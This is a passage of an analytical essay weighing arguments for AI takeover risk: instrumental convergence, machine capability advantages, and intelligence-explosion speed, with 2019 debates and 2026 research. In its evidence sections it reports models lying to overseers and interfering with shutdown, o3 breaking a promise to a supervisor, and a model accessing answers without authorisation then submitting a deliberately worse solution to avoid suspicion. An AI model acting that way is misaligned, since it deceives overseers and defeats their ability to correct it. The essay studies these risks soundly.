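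The proof doesn't depend on a survival instinct or malice, which settles one part of the argument in Russell's favour, but it has two large gaps. First, it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while engineers choose objectives for a purpose and may choose ones that favour shutdown. Second, it concerns optimal policies, while training produces a system that did well enough on its training tasks and may be far from optimal elsewhere. In a follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the optimality requirement by showing that similar tendencies hold for decision procedures that aren't optimal, if changing a parameter can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Whether real training works like that is an empirical question.

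### The public exchange of 2019

In 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't fear the Terminator", a short article in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook thread that followed, which is still probably the best record of mainstream AI researchers arguing about the premise with each other.

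A commenter objected that survival and power help with almost any goal, and Russell added the coffee robot. LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards. He had five specific answers:

- The robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee.
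- Only very stupid designers would give such a machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
- Only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add terms later.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person without any intelligence.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the rogue would always win with similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

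The answer about delivery is correct for one cup, but not for a robot with a standing order to keep the office supplied. The answer about adding terms later is more serious, but as Omohundro argued, a machine that optimises its present objective has a reason to prevent people from changing that objective. LeCun said that engineers could modify a machine's firmware directly, which is true only if the machine can't stop them.

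Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that killing people is risky, since they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about that could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only described the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador's force field is less violent than the button, but people lose control either way. Zador then offered the analogy of answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but hardly natural or likely.

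In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought the thread might confuse a newcomer. He thought the participants should have asked how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about an agent's possible objectives, or how likely a system is to learn to seek power.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a robot able to kill without teaching it that a life matters more than coffee. Russell replied that researchers build machines with the wrong values all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary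 case of engineers noticing a side effect and fixing it.

By the end they agreed on quite a lot. LeCun proposed that people must be able to update a system's objective, because nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed one. He thought the remaining risk was accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody can modify and enough power to threaten humanity, and he considered that risk low. But the convergence thesis is a reason to expect those features to occur together, since a capable system with a bad objective would try to stop people from changing that objective.

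Bengio moderated the discussion and took a middle position. He found it unclear whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values, but reasonable to think that they would in future. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not, which would mean they partly disagreed about how much risk to accept. When LeCun suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, Bengio objected that neural networks trained to evaluate another network's output are known to tend towards bias, and that if the evaluator stays fixed, the other network ends up exploiting its faults.

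He also liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives. But he believed dangerous machines were not "for tomorrow", and said he and LeCun both considered the real problem quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. So four years before he went public, he already accepted the mechanism as possible. He also worried that a single person might unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power, which the others had hardly discussed.

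### Hinton's and Bengio's versions since 2023

Hinton reduces the convergence thesis to one subgoal. He argues that an AI agent must be able to set subgoals to be useful, and that it will soon find that getting more control helps with almost anything. This version is easy to follow and doesn't require a machine that maximises a single number, but it is vaguer than Bostrom's list. An agent that books flights works better if it controls a calendar and a credit card, but Hinton doesn't explain how it gets from there to control over people. That step depends on how ambitious the goal is and how much the agent can do.

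Bengio relies least on the instrumental convergence thesis. In his 2023 estimate of the risk, a person may tell an AI to preserve itself, which makes survival a final goal that somebody chose. This easily answers LeCun's question of why designers would be so stupid, because some people are malicious or reckless and it takes only a few. But the argument then depends on who has access to powerful systems and is less about what intelligence does by default. Bengio still uses convergence for cases in which nobody intends harm.

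### Evidence from real systems

In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that debating the risk without even the beginning of a design was like arguing about the sex of angels. Companies now sell AI agents that choose their own steps in long tasks, so researchers can test the premise about instrumental subgoals on them.

Between 2024 and 2026 several groups tested whether language models would protect themselves. In a typical experiment, a model works as an agent in a fictional setting, receives information that someone intends to replace it or shut it down, and has some way to prevent this. Some models lied to their overseers or interfered with the shutdown. This is good evidence that a model can infer that it must keep running to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that models tend to act this way in ordinary use, because results that change a great deal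 with the wording of the prompt are at least partly artefacts of it. Many prompts told the model to pursue its goal at any cost or left it few other options, so the model only had to infer that preventing the shutdown would serve the goal it had been given. Where the prompt was milder, the model may have been imitating stories about AI, or may have treated the instruction to finish the task as taking priority.

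A 2026 experiment on reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, avoids much of this problem. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour an automatic grader scores highly, and a reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people often confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward while behaving exactly as intended, for example if it declines to cheat only because a grader might catch it.

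That last case shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for it by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the difference between them shows whose preference they follow. The researchers left the grader's preference out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test and choose the answer that makes it look good. They first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular authority. It generally identified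 the right one, though the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader's influence grew from the early stages to the late ones, clearly on two of the four main coding tests but with mixed results on the other two. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the model's behaviour about as much in the late stages as in the early ones.

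In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It almost stopped breaking its promise after it saw documents in which the grader valued honesty, even though those documents also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring that it finish the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern.

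Both copies received the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference. But the result doesn't demonstrate a convergent subgoal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as a final goal from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Only the second would fit Bostrom's thesis, and their method can't tell the two apart. If approval is the final goal, the experiment supports the other part of Russell's argument, that training can instil the wrong objective. It would also fit poorly with Omohundro's expectation that capable systems would guard against counterfeit success.

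A case they take from Anthropic's documentation comes closer to instrumental convergence. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealment was a means to another end, and it depended on the model's expectations about its overseers. But this is a single episode of a model hiding a shortcut, and it isn't evidence about whether the model wanted to survive or gain power.

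The o3 result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. It is weaker than o3, so it may have been less able to learn about graders, or the effect may be specific to OpenAI's training. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency, but by very different amounts in different models. In two open models trained this way by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the average shift towards the grader on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

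### Why such traits might spread in training

If training favours these habits for general reasons, the o3 result should recur in other capable models. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a way to measure those reasons, called trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they verified it empirically on different training pipelines and models.

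One such pressure may be variety in training. A trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind, but a habit of working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more diversity is needed.

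A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers have a trait and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.4. If training multiplies each kind of answer in proportion to its score, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60% (0.5 × 0.6, divided by the overall average score of 0.5), even if the trait isn't part of the grading. In a simulated training run, a trait with no effect on reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

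This research explains how models could acquire dispositions that nobody designed or prompted, but it does not show that power-seeking is one of them. The same mechanism could equally produce harmless habits, and it would spread honesty if honest answers scored better. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour. It calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise, partly because developers can arrange training so that well-meaning models score almost as well.

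### The objections and Häggström's reply

LeCun's best remaining objection, made in the 2019 thread, is that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. He asked why orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, don't try to dominate anyone. An orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others and no way to plan for it, so the example is weaker evidence about a machine that can plan for months. But he is right that the thesis predicts which way these subgoals push behaviour, not how strongly.

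Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, pointed to the same weakness in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that systems can be useful without being goal-directed in the strong sense the theory needs, and that commercial pressure may not be strong enough to produce systems that are. Goals can also be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. This answers Omohundro's chess robot example quite well, provided that the robot's goal is to win the current game. It is less reassuring about AI agents that companies use to run projects for weeks.

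More than a decade of messy experience has made Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, somewhat sceptical of predicting AI behaviour from first principles, as the theory of instrumental convergence does. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes the theory as the intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

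Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and appeal to authority. He replies that nobody ever denied the complications and that the word "inevitably" is uncharitable. He says that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes the predictions likely to fail in ways that are good for humanity, he should give everyone the actual reasons. Häggström also criticises Amodei's remark on a podcast that "we would know it" if a data centre contained the equivalent of a country of geniuses, because a misaligned system might hide its abilities, as Bostrom warned in 2014.

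The demand for reasons is fair, but Amodei gives one in the essay. He thinks the theory rests on an unstated assumption that a machine will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that real models are psychologically more complex, with many tendencies learned from human writing. This is a good argument against the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but a weaker one against the premise, because more access or less supervision could still serve several of a model's mixed motives. Amodei also gives misalignment a chapter among the risks, so he and Häggström disagree less about whether the danger exists than about how much theory alone can establish. Häggström needs only the claim that capable systems with bad goals would probably seek power, and the experiments so far neither confirm nor refute it.

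## The capability gap between machines and people

The third premise the scientists kept is that AI systems will far exceed people in ability and that this advantage will give them power. The premise matters because a system with bad goals that seeks power is dangerous only if it can get it. A chess program with a reason to stay switched on, for example, still couldn't stop anyone from unplugging it. The evidence that AI systems will far exceed people in ability is considerably better than the evidence that this will give them power.

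### A long scale of minds

The older case started from a very strong version of the premise. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field" and argued that one would exist within the first third of this century.

Yudkowsky used a drawing to convey how far above people such a mind might be. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he complained that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He instead drew mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continued far to the right. He argued that the idiot and Einstein have nearly identical designs because they have the same brain parts, and that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the drawing at a conference in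 2006, Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

Hofstadter had a point, because people may differ little in brain design and still differ a lot in ability. Bostrom himself wrote in *Superintelligence* that minor changes in a brain's size and wiring can have major consequences, as a comparison of humans with other apes shows. Chess programs were beating amateurs by the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about thirty years to cross the human range.

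The older singularitarian case relied on hardware and self-redesign to argue that machines could reach the far end of the intelligence scale, since the scale's length is not evidence that anything ever will. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of ten advantages. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals between processors travel at the speed of light. Human working memory holds four or five items.

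In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a paper for MIRI, Sotala (2012) calculated that a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than a month every year. Sotala also argued that a program that understands its own code can improve it, and that better code can matter more than better machines. For example, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

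Sotala also pointed out that there is a limit to how much adding processors can speed up a task. If a fraction *f* of the task can run in parallel on *n* processors, the task finishes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. With *f* = 0.95, a thousand processors give a speedup of about 20, and a million barely improve on that, because the remaining 5% still has to run one step at a time. Extra hardware would often let a machine solve bigger problems without thinking much faster.

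### Hinton's two kinds of computation

These arguments were about machines nobody had built. Hinton reached a similar conclusion from machines he had worked on, partly because some of his own research failed. In his last years at Google he looked for learning methods that would suit low-power, brain-like hardware. The methods worked on small networks but fell behind backpropagation on large ones. Backpropagation, the standard method, traces a network's errors back through its layers to work out how to change each connection. In early 2023 Hinton gave up his long-held belief that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains.

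Hinton presented the new view that May in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. The abstract of a later lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), gives a fuller version.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. On digital hardware the weights can be saved as a file, and any suitable computer that loads the file can run exactly the same model. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because the knowledge is not lost when the hardware is destroyed, but it requires precisely made chips and a great deal of energy.

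The alternative is to let the quirks of a particular piece of analog hardware become part of the calculation, as a brain does. This saves energy in two ways. First, in an analog circuit, voltage multiplied by conductance gives an electric current, so the circuit multiplies in one step. A digital chip needs roughly 256 one-bit operations for a comparable multiplication, according to a summary of a recent Hinton lecture, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Second, *Mortal Computation* (2023) explains that an ordinary computer stores its weights apart from its processor, so it spends energy moving them from long-term storage through working memory to the processor. In a brain, each connection both stores its strength and uses it in the computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model takes megawatts, at least 50,000 times as much.

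But weights that suit one analog device are useless on any other, and they are lost when that device dies. Hinton calls this mortal computation. A newer device can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. People teach each other in roughly the same way.

Digital copies of a model can share what they learn directly. Suppose three copies read different documents, and one connection has a weight of 0.50 in all of them. Learning from these documents would raise the weight by 0.04 in the first copy, lower it by 0.01 in the second, and raise it by 0.03 in the third. The average change is +0.02, so every copy sets the weight to 0.52, and the other connections are updated the same way. Each copy has then learned something from all three sets of documents, though it read only one. This works because a given connection plays the same role in every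 copy, whereas two brains have no matching connections to average.

Hinton told an interviewer in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a model with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits in each exchange. A sentence carries about 100 bits. On those figures, one exchange carries ten billion times as much. Hinton's estimates of the advantage vary. In June 2025 he put it at millions of times, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, while Stellar Moments reports him saying billions. Bengio uses the same argument and credits Hinton for it.

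In 2014 Bostrom listed this among the advantages of machines. He imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. He added that the first uploads could not easily do this, because copied brains would have no common format for their memories. The advantage therefore applies to artificial networks, and the premise does not need uploading. Hinton showed that engineers already train large models in the way Bostrom had speculated about.

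Hinton's comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage because it measures bits rather than knowledge. One sentence can teach a person that a mushroom is poisonous, while a network may need many examples and trillions of tiny adjustments. In 2022 Russell treated the same facts as a weakness. He wrote that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, yet their understanding was still brittle and often parrot-like. People also pool knowledge through books, and much of the models' knowledge comes from those books. Hinton's argument therefore explains why a chatbot has thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. His further claim that such systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us" depends on what they can do with that knowledge.

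### Russell and Bengio drop the single scale

Russell rejects the idea behind Yudkowsky's line because abilities vary so much from one AI system to another. He wrote in 2022 that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. This variation means there will be no single moment when AI overtakes people. By the time a system is good at everything people do, it will almost certainly have been far ahead in many areas for some time, because computers have much more speed, memory and capacity to take in data.

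The technology writer Kevin Kelly found the same observation more reassuring. He argued that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not protect chimpanzees from people.

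Bengio's argument assumes less capability than Russell's. He calls a superhuman AI "superdangerous" if it would threaten humanity once it had the wrong goals. The skills he worries about are strategic reasoning, persuasion, inventing new technology, and coding and hacking. A system that is good with language but bad at controlling robots could still pay or manipulate people to act for it, and organised criminals might do the work without knowing who had hired them. Bengio adds that even a virus, which has no intelligence, could destroy humanity. But this example doesn't support his case for loss of control, which requires a system that can outmanoeuvre people's attempts to stop it, as a virus can't.

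Yudkowsky's side has since allowed for the weaker version. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

### From ability to power

Russell's best-known argument for the second half of the premise is the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Gardels reports that Hinton made the point more generally in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, saying there is little historical evidence of lesser intelligences escaping domination by a superior one. Hinton allowed one exception, a baby that controls its mother, which he attributed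 to evolution having made mothers unable to bear the crying.

*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on LessWrong, offers another explanation for the gorillas' fate. Perhaps people were just intelligent enough to develop complex language, and language gave them their power. If so, the advantage came from crossing a threshold once, and more intelligence need not bring another leap. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's long line, but much less of a problem for Hinton, who argues that digital systems have a better way to share knowledge than language. The comparison is also weak for both of them because gorillas did not design people, test them or control their electricity supply. Hinton accepts that AI would depend on people at first, and told an audience in 2023 that it might keep us around for a while "to keep the power stations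 running", as Brown reported.

Wars of conquest are a closer test because both sides were human. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that small European forces with better technology and strategy seized large territories within a few years. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. In later discussion he said that local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army and agreed that such a conquest may require a society already in disarray. The role of allies makes the precedent more relevant to Bengio's scenario, in which an AI works through people, but the precedent applies to fewer situations if conquest requires disarray.

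LeCun points out that the cleverest people do not usually rule, and that politicians often have staff smarter than they are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observed in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. On that definition, "more intelligent systems will have more power" is close to a tautology. Sotala had avoided this problem by separating intelligence from "optimization power", which also includes an agent's allies and resources.

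Defenders of the premise can reply that clever advisers and their bosses are close together on Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, so these cases are not evidence about a much larger gap. But Cortés and the Aztecs were just as close in intelligence, so the conquest can only illustrate a gap in technology and organisation. An AI would have to build up that kind of advantage while people were in a position to notice.

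### Abilities in 2026

In Yudkowsky's example from 2001, an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis turned the solar system into computing hardware. An AI has since helped prove the hypothesis without doing this. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. That proof was also machine-checked, as Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

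The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their vision is much weaker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. The researchers designed the exam to find weak spots, using questions that some model had already got wrong. Even so, no human mathematician who could prove the Riemann Hypothesis would be this unreliable on such easy questions.

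Bostrom's 1998 definition does not fit these systems, since they are not ahead of people in practically every field. Russell's account fits well, and the date when AI overtook people differs from one ability to another. The results also partly support Yudkowsky within mathematics, where models went from unreliable school arithmetic to famous open problems in a few years.

Whether Bengio's version fits depends on which abilities are ahead. Coding, which is on his list, is well advanced. The proofs and software tasks are weak evidence about strategic reasoning and no evidence about persuasion. Poor visual perception is a small handicap for a system that works through text and people it hires.

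Unreliability may be a larger gap. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred steps without a mistake about 5% of the time. This matters less in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or software test exposes the mistake and the system can try again. A system trying to take power from people who are watching it might not get a second attempt.

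## How fast the transition would go

The scientists seem at first to have loosened the fourth premise, fast takeoff, but whether they did depends on which of three claims is meant: when AI will reach human level, how quickly it will improve after that, or how sure anyone can be of either. The first two are separate, since someone could expect human-level AI in 2090 and superintelligence a month later, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of gradual progress.

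The transhumanists confused these claims less than their critics supposed. In the Edge.org discussion of 2014, the physicist Lee Smolin complained that they seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* replied that MIRI's own estimates of when human-level AI would arrive covered a very wide range of dates. It added that Bostrom and others expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did. In a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. MIRI wanted safety work to start early because it expected the work to take several decades.

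Yudkowsky named early dates as targets. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed finishing a "seed AI" by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Such an AI would start out less intelligent than people and overtake them by recursive self-improvement. He set 2010 as a deadline to come before the nanotechnological war he expected, and wrote that it was not the most likely date.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

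In 1965, I. J. Good argued that once machines could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his argument shows only that improvement could continue, not how quickly. If each generation of machines took twice as long to design as the last, progress could go on forever without an explosion.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the pace in late 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI could use each improvement to its own design to make further improvements. Evolution built the human brain, and brains then built science and industry, but nobody could use science to redesign the brain. He compared the AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, where adding more uranium made little visible difference until each splitting atom caused slightly more than one other to split.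 He thought a single project might go from unimpressive to unstoppable within weeks or even hours.

Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous and spread through trade and imitation, so a small team would find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world. He still expected growth to be fast. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow enormously faster, and he calculated that another similar transition would cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. So the two men disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would get all the benefit.

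Yudkowsky was once closer to Hanson's position. In the 1999 plan, he thought that a private effort probably wouldn't be fast enough and that building a seed AI would take a whole industry, with volunteers around the world contributing code. He withdrew this in a later note and favoured a private research team, because he had come to think a seed AI might need fewer resources. Hanson has been mostly right so far about the resources needed. Today's AI came from large companies with huge computing budgets and learned from an enormous stock of human writing.

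### The mathematics of an explosion

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimisation power applied to it (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). While people do the designing, optimisation power grows only as fast as they add staff and computers. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with the system's own ability.

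Call that ability *I*, and suppose that optimisation power is proportional to it. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows at the rate *kI*, where *k* is a constant. The result is exponential growth, *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), with a fixed doubling time.
- If each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is *kI*². Then *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at time 1/(*kI*₀).
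- If each gain makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance rises in proportion to √*I*, the rate is *k*√*I*. Then *I* = (√*I*₀ + *kt*/2)², which grows only with the square of time.

Suppose that ability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year, so that all three cases begin with growth of 50% a year.

| Rate of growth | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
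| *k*√*I* | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| *kI* | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| *kI*² | 1.33 | 2.00 | infinite | – |

No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation in the last case must fail before two years are up, when the system runs into limits on energy, hardware or something else. But the predicted value reaches 20 after 1.9 years and 100 after 1.98, so a great deal could happen before the equation fails. After six months the three cases are still so close that anyone measuring progress with noisy data could not tell which one they were in.

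The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the optimistic assumptions about growth are wrong. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. Ideas generally get harder to find. For example, maintaining the regular doubling of chip density came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement at tasks such as chess. He adds that a process usually slows when it reaches its tightest bottleneck, however fast the other parts go.

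The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Over the same decades, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown roughly as much, far exceeding the 18-fold increase needed. The bottleneck argument is harder to answer. If AI did 90% of the work of AI research instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster.

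### The scientists' ranges

When Bengio and Hinton went public in 2023, they talked mostly about when superhuman AI would arrive. In his FAQ, Bengio estimated 5 to 20 years with 95% confidence, down from his earlier range of 20 to 100 years. Hinton also estimated 5 to 20 years that May, "but without much confidence". He had earlier thought that AI was 30 to 50 years or more from overtaking people.

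Bengio's range is quite confident, though all these ranges sound modest beside Good's "unquestionably". It puts a 95% chance on the years 2028 to 2043. In the survey that MIRI cited in 2014, the dates for a 10% chance and a 90% chance were 46 years apart. The older case was therefore often more cautious about timing.

Bengio was less definite about speed. He wrote that society would have a chance to adapt if intelligence grew slowly enough, but that growth that was too quick would greatly increase the danger of mishaps. He worried most that someone might find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already existed, and suddenly have a dangerous system far more capable than any other. Such a jump wouldn't require an AI that improves itself.

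Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI could set off rapid progress if it matched the best AI researchers, even if it couldn't match people at everything. Once a company has trained one such system, it can run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and they can pool what they learn. The copies build better AI, which speeds up the work again, so going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of months". He also wrote that progress could stall, in which case human-level AI might take decades.

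Bengio therefore became more specific about how fast the transition would go, even as he grew less sure when it would happen. Bostrom reserved "fast takeoff" for minutes, hours or days and called months or years "moderate", so Bengio's version is slower than the fastest ones. It is also close to Yudkowsky's on the point he and Hanson disputed, since Bengio thought all those copies might work inside a single corporation. The scientists kept the premise, though their main case no longer depended on it. Russell similarly took Good's explosion seriously in *Human Compatible*, while allowing that returns might diminish until the process stopped.

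### Automated AI research in 2026

By 2026 the premise was back near the centre of the argument. On 28 July an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies building the most advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026) put the number above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the effect of automation on AI progress is hard to predict, but that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

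Two months later Hinton and Bengio revived Good's term "intelligence explosion". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper they wrote with 20 others, and defines such an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. The summary says preliminary evidence suggests the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, which directly answers objections like Thorstad's. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age when AI develops AI"), reports that the paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They think AI could, within two years, do most of the complex research projects that now take people months.

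Hinton repeated the warning in November. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told a Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

The paper cites Anthropic's report that by August AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Despite this steep rise, the company would get through its work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74) if AI's share took no staff time and people did the rest at their old pace. A larger gain would require AI to help people with the remaining 74% or do extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

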